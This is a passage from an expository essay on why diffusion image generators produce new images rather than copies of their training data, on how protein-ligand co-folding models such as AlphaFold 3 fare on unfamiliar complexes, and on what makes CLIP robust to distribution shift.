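Each entry of $\eta$ is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $a$ sets the noise level and runs from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The network receives $y$ and the noise level and is trained to output $\eta$, with squared error as the loss. This is the same kind of fitting as with the taxi fares, except that the inputs and outputs are whole images. Each training image can also yield any number of examples, because the noise is different every time.

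Many clean images could have led to the same $y$. The squared error is lowest if the network averages over them, weighting each by the probability that it was the source. Let $\hat x(y)$ be this average clean image. Knowing it is equivalent to knowing the average noise, since $y$ is a mixture of the two. It also gives the score, the direction in which a small change to $y$ raises its probability fastest. If $p(y)$ is the distribution of noisy images at a given noise level, then

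$$s(y)=\nabla\log p(y)=\frac{\sqrt a\,\hat x(y)-y}{1-a}.$$

The score therefore points from the noisy image towards a scaled-down copy of the best guess. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and follows the equation $-dy/dt=\gamma_t\,(y+s_t(y))$ in small steps from high noise to low. Time $t$ is 0 for clean images and increases towards pure noise, and $\gamma_t$ depends on how fast $a$ changes. The score term pulls $y$ towards the guess, and the other term undoes the scaling. This version adds no further randomness along the way, so the initial noise determines the final image.

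### The best fit copies the training set

With a finite training set $x_1,\dots,x_n$, we can calculate $\hat x(y)$ exactly. If $x_i$ was the source, the noise must have been $(y-\sqrt a\,x_i)/\sqrt{1-a}$, and the normal distribution gives the probability density of that noise. Each training image was equally likely to be picked, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\hat x(y)=\sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{\exp\big(-\|y-\sqrt a\,x_i\|^2/2(1-a)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(-\|y-\sqrt a\,x_j\|^2/2(1-a)\big)}.$$

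The best possible output is a weighted average of the training images, with weights that fall with squared distance from the noisy input. When there is a lot of noise, the weights are nearly equal and the output is a blur of the whole collection. As the noise decreases, the nearest image gets almost all the weight. For example, if the noise variance $1-a$ is 0.01 and one training image is closer than another by 1 in squared distance, the closer image gets $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, times the weight.

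Kamb and Ganguli describe the result as positive feedback. As $y$ moves towards one training image, that image's weight rises, which pulls $y$ towards it more strongly. The process ends when $y$ exactly matches a training image.

Overfitting is therefore a different problem for image generators than for classifiers, which can label all their training photographs correctly and still do well on new ones. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that a diffusion model can't both fit its training data perfectly and generalize, because a model with a perfect fit produces only copies of its training images.

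Training does little to make a network match the formula everywhere. At low noise levels, the training inputs all lie close to training images, so a new photograph with a little noise is out of distribution, and the network's output for it hardly affects the loss. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested such inputs by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs outside the training set. In a single step at low noise, the trained network removed the noise and kept most of the picture's coarse structure, whereas the exact formula replaced the picture with the nearest training image. At high noise levels, the two gave similar outputs.

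### Small patches and one rule for every position

Kamb and Ganguli argue that two properties of convolutional networks keep them from reaching the memorising optimum. One is locality, meaning each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The other is shift equivariance, meaning the network applies the same rule at every position.

We can find the best function under these constraints by the same reasoning as before. Write $y_{[p]}$ for the patch of the noisy image centred on pixel $p$. If the output at $p$ can depend only on this patch, the lowest squared error still comes from averaging over possible sources, but the probabilities have to come from the patch alone:

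$$\hat x_p=\sum_i w_{i,p}\,x_{i,p},\qquad w_{i,p}\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\|y_{[p]}-\sqrt a\,x_{i[p]}\|^2}{2(1-a)}\Big).$$

The weights for each pixel are scaled to add up to 1. Kamb and Ganguli call a generator that uses this rule a local score machine. Its formula resembles the memorising one, except that each pixel has its own set of weights, so the top left of the picture can come to match one training image while the bottom right comes to match another.

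Every patch in this machine still has to match training patches from the same position. Adding equivariance removes that restriction. A network that applies the same rule everywhere cannot use a pixel's position, so the average has to run over all the places the patch might have come from. Let $P$ be the set of all patches of the given size, from every position in every training image, and let $q_0$ be the centre pixel of patch $q$. The equivariant local score machine uses

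$$\hat x_p=\sum_{q\in P}w_{q,p}\,q_0,\qquad w_{q,p}\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\|y_{[p]}-\sqrt a\,q\|^2}{2(1-a)}\Big).$$

The generator needs locality to combine its training images in new ways, because equivariance alone would let it produce only shifted copies of them.

Kamb and Ganguli also proved that, if the process converges, each pixel in the finished image has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most closely matches the pixel's surroundings. They call such an image a patch mosaic.

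Real convolutional networks are not perfectly equivariant, because designers usually surround each image with a border of zeros. A patch that overlaps the border contains some information about its position. Kamb and Ganguli therefore compared most networks with a machine that matches edge patches only with training patches at the same distance from the edge, and corner patches only with training patches from the same corner.

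### One black image and one white image

Suppose the training set consists of one image in which every pixel is black (−1) and one in which every pixel is white (+1). The memorising formula then simplifies to

$$\hat x_p=\tanh\Big(\frac{\sqrt a}{1-a}\sum_q y_q\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all pixels. Every pixel gets the same guess, so the whole image turns white if the initial noise adds up to more than zero and black if it adds up to less.

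Now shrink the patch to a single pixel. Only one term of the sum is left, and

$$\hat x_p=\tanh\Big(\frac{\sqrt a\,y_p}{1-a}\Big).$$

Each pixel now settles independently, turning white if its starting value was positive and black if it was negative, so an image with $N$ pixels can end up in $2^N$ ways. A two-by-two image has 16 possible outcomes, two of which were in the training set. A 32-by-32 image has $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$.

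Almost all of these images are random speckle. They are new, but they resemble the training images only in the colours of their pixels. Kamb and Ganguli worked through the case of three-by-three patches, which produce more orderly images. Each pixel must have the majority colour of its patch, so at least four of its eight neighbours must share its colour. A lone black dot on white is impossible, and so is a two-by-two black square, because each of its pixels has only three black neighbours. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide are possible. If the left and right edges of the image join up, colouring the 16 pairs of columns independently gives 65,536 striped images, and many other patterns meet the condition. With a patch as large as the image, only the two training images remain.

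### Predicting individual images

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four collections of small images. The ResNet had eight layers, and each output pixel could depend on at most a 17-by-17 patch of a 32-by-32 image. The U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, could in principle use the whole image. They left out normalisation layers, which can carry information across the image. They gave each network and the matching formula the same initial noise, 100 times per collection, and compared the images pixel by pixel.

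The table gives the median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The last row is for a network with attention layers.

| Training images | Network | Equivariant local machine | Local machine | Memorising formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| MNIST (digits) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
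| CelebA (faces) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CelebA (faces) | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

These predictions are of individual images, which is a much harder test than predicting average quality or variety. The U-Net trained on faces is an exception, because the local machine without equivariance predicts its images better. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout that collection, so a pixel's position is useful information. The U-Net can infer that position from the image border even for pixels near the centre, where the ResNet's patch doesn't reach the border.

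The theory's only fitted hyperparameter is the patch size, which needs a value for every step of the process. Kamb and Ganguli ran the trained network on a separate set of noise inputs and, at each step, chose the size for which the formula best matched the network's output. The sizes start large and shrink to three by three. Kamb and Ganguli had no way to predict them in advance, so someone who knew only the data and the architecture could not have made the theory's predictions.

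The agreement also depends on the number of steps used. The figures in the table come from running the networks in 150 steps and the formula in 20. When both used 20 steps, the ResNet's figure on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.95 to 0.90. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

Diffusion models are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers or limbs. The networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same defects from the same noise. In the later stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture becomes a sleeve cannot depend on how many sleeves are elsewhere.

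Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, derived a similar formula for images in which each pixel has one of $K$ values. The noise leaves a pixel unchanged with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise replaces it with a random value. The weight of a training patch is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels that differ from the noisy patch and $\beta=\log(1+\alpha K/(1-\alpha))$. With two values and $\alpha=0.5$, each mismatch divides the weight by three. They fixed the patch size when they built the network, and the noise determines $\beta$, so they could test the formula without fitting it to the trained network.

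On CIFAR-10 images with eight values per pixel, the formula and the trained network gave the same most probable value 92 per cent of the time for three-by-three patches and 82 per cent for seven-by-seven patches. There are about $10^{44}$ possible seven-by-seven patches, so most noisy patches of that size have no close match in a training set of 5,000 images. The gap narrowed as Bechara and colleagues added training images.

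The coverage problem is worse when the noise hides pixels completely instead of changing them. The exact formula then counts only training patches that match every visible pixel. If none do, the formula is undefined, although a trained network still produces an output. Bechara and colleagues approximated most of their networks much more closely by also counting near matches, but they had to fit $\beta$ to each network.

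Both formulas require a sum over every patch in the training set. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, looked for a simpler description of the early stages, when the image is still mostly noise. Starting from locality and equivariance, they used methods from physics to reduce the process to an equation with a few coefficients, similar to the heat equation. In networks trained on digits, the statistical dependence between two distant pixels grew roughly as the equation predicts.

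### What attention adds

Many image generators also contain attention layers, which violate the locality assumption because the result at one position can depend on every other position, with weights that depend on the image's content. Kamb and Ganguli still applied their formula to a public U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, reusing the patch sizes they had fitted to the ResNet. Its median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the memorising formula.

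The median covers three kinds of result. Some of the network's images were incoherent and closely resembled the predicted mosaic. Others showed a coherent object with little resemblance to the prediction. In the largest group, the network produced a recognisable object whose shapes and colours largely followed the mosaic, often with a smoother background. Attention seems to organise the patches into objects, though Kamb and Ganguli had no theory of how it does this.

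Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) took a first step in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* by extending the theory to a convolutional network with a final attention layer. Their analysis suggests that this layer makes the arrangement of local features consistent across the whole image, and they confirmed this on a dataset designed to test it.

The importance of attention also depends on the noise level. Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, studied diffusion transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. They restricted a trained network to a limited number of patches and compared ways of choosing them. At low noise, choosing the patches that received the most attention in that image gave lower errors than any of the fixed rules. At high noise, choosing the nearest patches worked as well or better. The choices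 also transferred between networks. Patches chosen using attention from a model with 131 million parameters were useful for one with 459 million. The advantage at low noise fits the account of the extra sleeves, because small fixed patches cause problems at that stage.

### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Lukoianov and colleagues attribute locality to correlations between pixels in the training images, disputing the claim that it comes from convolution. Diffusion transformers have no built-in bias towards nearby patches, yet one trained on CIFAR-10 depended on nearly the same neighbourhoods as a U-Net. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025), by Matthew Niedoba and colleagues, likewise notes that models with different architectures tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data.

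A linear denoiser shows how data alone can produce locality. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the noise also has variance 1, the best linear estimate of the first clean pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because the pixel's own value is now reliable and the neighbour adds little. In a large image, the same calculation, known as the Wiener filter, gives wide neighbourhoods at high noise and narrow ones at low noise. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this pattern in trained networks.

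To show that the data could control these neighbourhoods, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image. This correlated distant pixels along the letter's strokes. When a U-Net was trained on the altered images, its output depended on input pixels in a W-shaped pattern. In a network trained on centred faces, the output near one eye depended partly on pixels around the other.

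They then replaced the square patches in the local machine with regions calculated from the Wiener filter and dropped equivariance. On a U-Net without attention, this raised $r^2$ from 0.30 to 0.59 on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.90 on faces and from 0.28 to 0.49 on digits. The plain Wiener filter, which uses only the average image and the correlations between pixels, also beat the original machine on all three. But a second U-Net trained from a different random start matched the first with $r^2$ of 0.85, 0.98 and 0.97, so the new formula still misses much of what the two networks share.

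These scores are far below the ones Kamb and Ganguli reported for their machine. The two teams tested different networks, and their measures may differ too. Lukoianov and colleagues use a version of $r^2$ that penalises errors in brightness and contrast and can be negative. Kamb and Ganguli's tables label their figures as correlations, which ignore such errors.

The experiment with the letter W is good evidence that data shape the neighbourhoods a flexible network uses, but it does not show that data explain why networks generate new images. The memorising formula also depends only on the data, and it fits the training images better than any local rule does. Something about the network or its training must therefore keep it from reaching that optimum.

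*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) shows how much the architecture matters by comparing variants of a U-Net trained on the same 1,000 faces and started from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, generated new and fairly realistic faces. Adding a fourth shrinking stage, which widens the area each pixel can depend on, made it mostly copy training images. With only two stages, the faces were badly distorted. The size of this area doesn't fully explain the results, because a version with the same area but fewer channels (the separate values computed at each position) produced blurred faces.

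Levine and Weiss also proved that a purely linear denoiser generates samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data. Such a denoiser does not memorise its training images, but it captures nothing about them beyond these two statistics. Two collections with the same mean and covariance therefore give identical results, however different their images are. Levine and Weiss used a very small training set in their experiments, which makes copying more likely than in commercial systems.

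The architecture seems to limit which pixels can affect one another, and the data to determine which of the available dependencies reduce the loss. Lukoianov and colleagues come close to this view in a later version of their paper, whose abstract describes the main role of architectures as being "to capture locality patterns inherent in the data".

### How long copying takes to learn

Another reason large models rarely copy, according to Marion and Wu, is that their training stops before memorisation starts. Earlier studies found that the number of training steps before a diffusion model starts to memorise grows in proportion to the number of training images. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and found that larger training sets delayed memorisation, while larger networks started memorising sooner. With many millions of images, the delay could be longer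 than any practical training run. They think the question of why large models do not memorise is essentially solved, and that researchers should now study what the models learn before memorisation would begin.

Their experiments varied the size of the U-Net but not its basic design, so they cannot show how much locality contributes. They do show that a U-Net can memorise if it is trained for long enough, which means that training can override its bias towards locality. In the ResNet, by contrast, no amount of training lets an output pixel depend on anything outside its 17-by-17 patch. Kamb reports in the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, that the theory also predicts the output of more powerful diffusion models early in training. These models may therefore pass through a patch-mosaic stage before they learn longer-range dependencies.

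## Protein and image models on unfamiliar inputs

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, is also a diffusion model, but it generates the positions of atoms instead of pixels. It takes the sequence of a protein and the chemical structure of a small molecule, called a ligand, and predicts the shape of the two bound together, a task called co-folding. Many drugs are ligands, and chemists designing new drugs want to know how a molecule unlike any earlier one will fit into its target protein. The training examples come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of measured structures.

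### Runs N' Poses

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Its benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that the PDB released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for all four models.

Complexes with later dates can still resemble the training data, because laboratories often study small variations on known molecules. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore measured how similar each new complex was to those in the training data by multiplying two numbers. The first is how far the new and old ligands overlap in volume and chemical features once aligned. The second is the share of the new binding pocket that lines up with the old one. If the ligands overlap by 80 per cent and the pockets by 60, the similarity is 48 per cent.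 A training complex scores high only if it has a similar ligand, in a similar pose, in a similar pocket. Each new complex's final score is its similarity to the closest training complex, and three quarters of the ligands scored above 50.

A prediction had to meet two conditions to count as a success. The first concerns the distance between the predicted atom positions $x_i$ and the measured ones $y_i$, after lining up the two binding sites:

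$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-y_i\|^2}<2\ \text{Å}.$$

An ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The second condition is a score above 0.8 out of 1 for how well a prediction reproduces the distances between ligand and protein atoms. About 8 per cent of predictions met the first condition but failed the second, typically because the ligand was in the right place but the pocket around it was wrong.

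For all four models, success rose with similarity to the training data. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested seven co-folding models on the same benchmark and also required predictions to be physically possible. Among the tenth of cases whose ligands were chemically most similar to training ligands, 80.8 per cent of the top predictions were correct, compared with 24.9 per cent among the least similar tenth.

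The lowest-similarity bands contain few complexes. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page lists 76 complexes with a similarity between 0 and 20 and 477 between 80 and 100, in a version of the benchmark that leaves out very common ligands. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) ran four models on 90 ligands from the lowest band of the full benchmark. AlphaFold 3 got 26 right (28.9 per cent), ESMFold2 25, Protenix 19 and OpenDDE 14. With so few ligands, each percentage is uncertain by up to about nine points either way, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the models.

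Jang and colleagues also combined the models. They translated the internal representations of all four into the format of one, averaged them, and used that model to generate the structure from the average. For complexes of antibodies and their targets, this raised ESMFold2's success rate from 52 to 63 per cent. But in the lowest band of Runs N' Poses, the best combination scored 28.9 per cent, the same as AlphaFold 3 alone. The models may therefore all lack much the same information about unfamiliar ligands, perhaps because they were trained on largely the same archive.

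Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported in February that IsoDDE, its proprietary drug-design system, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the lowest band. The trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the figures as 50 per cent for IsoDDE and 23.3 per cent for AlphaFold 3. The company has not disclosed how the system works or exactly what it was trained on. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls it a major advance and suspects that it uses a novel method, while Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that nobody outside the company knows how much private structural data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that such data were essential. Using private data would affect how to interpret the result, because a complex that is far from everything in the PDB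 may be close to something in a drug company's archive.

AlphaFold 3's benchmark scores may slightly overstate its accuracy. According to a community review on PREreview, its developers chose between versions of the model using structures from September 2021 to January 2023, which overlaps with the period the benchmark covers.

### Familiar poses in familiar pockets

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar complexes are inherently harder to predict, which could explain why success falls as similarity to the training data falls. They used a conventional docking program, which searches for a good fit using a formula for the forces between atoms. When they gave it the measured bound shape of the protein and the location of the pocket, it did about equally well at every level of similarity. The program had an unrealistic advantage, since nobody knows that shape in advance, but the result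 suggests that the physics of the unfamiliar complexes is not unusual.

They also built a baseline that copies from the training data. It finds the most similar training complex, lays the new ligand over the old one where their structures match, and shifts atoms slightly to remove collisions. For complexes with high similarity to the training data, this came close to AlphaFold 3 when RMSD was the only criterion. The comparison favours the baseline, because finding the most similar complex required knowing the correct answer. Even so, copying a well-chosen example would be enough to explain much of AlphaFold 3's success in the upper similarity bands.

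In most of the errors, the models put the ligand in the right pocket but in the wrong pose. Even in the band from 30 to 40, the new protein shares on average more than 60 per cent of its sequence with the closest training complex, and the pockets overlap by more than 80 per cent.

Boltz-2 trained on structures up to June 2023, which gave it over 25,000 more entries than Boltz-1. The additional entries moved many test complexes into higher bands of similarity to the training data, but Boltz-2 did not do noticeably better than Boltz-1 at the same level of similarity. The models placed ligands with more than 100 close chemical relatives in the training data somewhat better, even in unfamiliar pockets. These ligands include molecules that occur in many different proteins, so variety in a ligand's surroundings may help more than additional examples of the same arrangement.

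### Binding sites that should no longer bind

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins so that the ligand should no longer fit. They first tested four models, including AlphaFold 3, on unaltered CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. All four placed ATP roughly correctly, and AlphaFold 3 placed it within 0.2 Å of its true position.

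They then replaced all 11 residues (amino-acid units) that touch ATP, in three different ways:

- Replacing them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed nearly everything that holds ATP in place, including several positive charges that attract its negatively charged end. All four models still predicted the same binding mode.
- Phenylalanine is bulky and repels water, so 11 copies of it should fill the pocket. Some models shifted the ligand, but two left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had atoms overlapping.
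- When every residue became one with dissimilar properties, the models kept ATP in its original site without changing its pose much.

CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on a complex of the enzyme MEK1 that the training data did not include. Three of the four models again kept the ligand close to its original pose under every alteration, and the fourth had failed even on the unaltered protein. They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard collection. After the binding site was disrupted, the model still put more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the same position. Among high-confidence predictions, 78 per cent were correct for the unaltered proteins, and 42 to 52 per cent still had the original pose after the changes.

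Nobody has made these altered proteins and measured what they do, so the expected answer rests on chemical reasoning. A co-folding model also has to place the ligand somewhere, because it cannot output that the ligand does not bind. Confidence scores gave little warning, since the share of unchanged poses hardly varied with confidence. The models did respond when Masters and colleagues changed a sugar instead of its protein. As they added methyl groups one at a time to make the sugar fit less well, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket at once and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

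This behaviour is understandable given the training data. CDK2 has 298 residues, so the altered protein keeps more than 96 per cent of its original residues. In the PDB, two proteins this similar usually hold the same ligand in the same way, and very few records show a ligand failing to bind. A function that maps a familiar protein to its usual pose fits such data about as well as one that computes the forces. The two functions give different predictions for a protein with a ruined pocket, but the training distribution contains almost no such proteins.

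### Which familiarity counts

AlphaFold 3 does well on an older benchmark, PoseBusters, but that benchmark mostly tests familiar cases. Masters and colleagues cite a success rate of about 81 per cent, and over 93 per cent when the model is told where the binding site is. However, 87 per cent of the PoseBusters complexes have a similarity above 50 on the scale of Škrinjar and colleagues. Sorting the complexes by the protein's sequence alone might not reveal a decline in accuracy, because sequence identity was the worst of the measures Broster and colleagues compared at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

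*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) examined how well models predict the strength of binding between a ligand and a protein, depending on how many public structures exist for the protein's family. A family here means proteins that share at least roughly 30 per cent of their sequence. For one model, Nesso-1, the correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.45 higher in families with more than 300 structures than in families with only one. The ligand's similarity to known ligands made no comparable difference. A simple statistical model that had never seen the test protein's family showed no such rise, and in families with five or fewer structures its correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1.

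This does not directly contradict Škrinjar and colleagues, who studied pose rather than binding strength and measured the distance to the nearest structure rather than the number of structures in a family. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also acknowledge that their count is only a proxy for what a model saw in training.

They also ran a smaller experiment on poses, testing Boltz-2 with and without one of its usual inputs. Co-folding models normally receive the protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. Positions that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein, so the alignment carries information about its shape. Without the alignment, Boltz-2 placed 2 per cent of ligands correctly in 50 proteins from families with a single structure, and 66 per cent in 50 from large families. With it, Boltz-2 placed 46 per cent correctly in the first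 group and still 66 per cent in the second, so much of the apparent failure to generalise came from the missing input. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the single-structure proteins are harder, since a conventional docking program that learns nothing from families also did worse on them, with 62 per cent against 86.

Chemists need to know in advance which predictions to trust. They cannot use Škrinjar and colleagues' similarity score for a new complex, because calculating it requires the measured pose. The models' confidence scores also help little in choosing among predictions for the same complex. In Broster and colleagues' tests, the most confident of 25 predictions for each complex had a correct pose 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for one chosen at random.

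They found that how closely the 25 predictions agree is a better signal. For each prediction, they measured the distances to the three most similar other predictions, capping each distance at 2 Å. If $\bar d$ is the average of all these distances in ångströms, the score is $S=1-\bar d/2$. If every prediction has three others 0.3 Å away, $S$ is 0.85. If none has another within 2 Å, $S$ is 0. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one had the higher score 86.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 77.1 per cent for similarity to the training data.

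The two signals sometimes conflict. One complex, 7LY6, has a similarity of only 4.6 per cent, yet all 25 predictions of every model were correct. Another, 7UY4, has a similarity of 90.2 per cent, but four of the six models never predicted it correctly. When agreement was high and similarity low, 82 per cent of top predictions were correct, compared with 31 per cent when agreement was low and similarity high. Broster and colleagues suggest that a network may pick up patterns that human measures of similarity miss. If so, the networks' behaviour still depends on the data, but the effect is easier to observe by sampling the fitted function than to calculate from the data. However, agreement does not guarantee that a prediction is correct, because a model can repeatedly predict the same wrong pose. One would expect this to happen on inputs like the altered binding sites, which Broster and colleagues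 did not test.

### Built-in and learned symmetry

Rotating a protein should not change how a ligand binds to it, and AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 handle this symmetry in different ways.

AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), builds the symmetry into its structure module, the part that produces coordinates. Each residue $i$ has its own coordinate frame, with a rotation $R_i$ and a position $t_i$, which turns a local point $q$ into the point $T_i(q)=R_iq+t_i$ in space. How much one residue influences another depends partly on the squared distance

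$$\|T_i(q_i)-T_j(k_j)\|^2,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are points that the network chooses in the two frames. Rotating or shifting the whole protein moves both points together, so the distance stays the same. The network then updates each residue relative to its own frame. The internal calculation is therefore invariant, and the resulting structure is equivariant, since it turns with the frames. This holds for any values of the parameters, even before training.

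AlphaFold 3's architecture does not enforce equivariance. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson et al., 2024) describes a diffusion module that works directly on atom coordinates. Training uses 48 copies of each structure, each randomly rotated, shifted and mixed with noise. The rotated copies push the network towards equivariance but don't make it exact. In effect, they widen the training distribution to cover all orientations, so none is unfamiliar.

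Abramson and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not need built-in symmetry and removed it to simplify the architecture. Jumper and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this in AlphaFold 2. When they replaced its invariant attention with a simpler step, accuracy fell only slightly, unless they also stopped the network from refining its output over repeated passes. But AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, so its success shows only that a very good model can do without built-in symmetry.

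Controlled comparisons on simpler problems mostly favour building the symmetry in. Johann Brehmer and colleagues, in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), trained equivariant and standard transformers to predict how rigid objects move when they collide. The equivariant networks needed fewer examples, although standard ones trained on rotated copies could catch up with enough passes through the data. The equivariant networks were more accurate at every computing budget tested. Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), found a stronger effect in networks that predict the forces between atoms. The equivariant networks improved faster as data and computing power increased, so their advantage grew.

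No comparison of this kind has been published for co-folding at the scale of AlphaFold 3, and the available results mix symmetry with other changes. The co-folding model in *Pearl* (2025) has an equivariant diffusion module. Taking the best of five attempts, it produced accurate and physically valid poses for 85.2 per cent of Runs N' Poses, against 74.4 per cent for AlphaFold 3, but its developers also trained it on a large amount of synthetic data. SigmaDock (Prat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the ligand into rigid pieces and reassembles them in the pocket with an equivariant network. It reached 79.9 per cent on PoseBusters with a fraction of AlphaFold 3's training data, but it starts from the measured shape of the protein, which makes the task easier.

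Built-in symmetry does not ensure good results on unfamiliar proteins. DiffDock-L, an older docking model, also uses an equivariant network, but in the pose experiment of Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, its success rate fell from 54 per cent in large protein families to 18 per cent in families with a single structure. SigmaDock's fell from 80 to 52 per cent. A rotated copy of a known complex is still the same complex, so rotational symmetry, whether built in or learned, gives a network no information about how a new ligand binds. Nobody has a simple transformation that turns one correct complex into a different correct one.

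### Image classifiers with the same architecture and different data

Retraining AlphaFold 3 several times without certain kinds of complex would test how much the training data matter. Researchers have run this kind of test on CLIP, an image model that Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for a picture and its own caption and different for mismatched pairs. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest, so it needs no labelled examples of the categories.

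CLIP attracted attention because it could classify pictures on which ordinary classifiers fail. On photographs from ImageNet, its largest version and ResNet-101, a standard network, both scored 76.2 per cent. On black-and-white sketches of the same thousand categories, ResNet-101 scored 25.2 per cent and CLIP 60.2. On ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys, ResNet-101 scored 37.7 per cent and CLIP 88.9.

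Comparing raw scores on sketches can be misleading, because classifiers that are better on photographs are usually better on sketches too. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

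Here $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy we would expect an ordinary classifier to have on the shifted images if its accuracy on standard images is $x$. It comes from a straight line fitted to the accuracies of many ordinary classifiers, after replacing each accuracy $a$ with $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.

Suppose for simplicity that the line has slope 1 and passes through ResNet-101. Then $\beta(0.762)$ is 0.252, and CLIP's effective robustness on sketches is $60.2-25.2=35$ percentage points. A classifier that scored 85 per cent on photographs and 40 per cent on sketches would beat ResNet-101 by 15 points on sketches. But the line predicts a sketch score of 37 per cent, so the classifier's effective robustness is only 3 points.

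The measure has a weakness when the classifiers were trained on different data. ImageNet photographs are the standard input for ResNet-101 but only one of many kinds of picture for CLIP. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing models after accounting for accuracy on samples from both training distributions. Under this comparison, much of CLIP's apparent advantage disappeared.

CLIP differs from ResNet-101 in its training data, its use of language and its loss function, any of which could explain its greater robustness. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions for about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model on them. This model was no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, even though it used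 language and CLIP's loss. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came from the greater variety of its training images.

The variety of CLIP's training data may help simply because pictures from the internet include many sketches and cartoons, which are also the kinds of image used to test it. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with about 200 million captioned pictures from LAION, a public collection. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that one. The pruned collection was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. CLIP models trained on it did worse on some tests, but their overall accuracy remained high and far above that of models trained on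 ImageNet.

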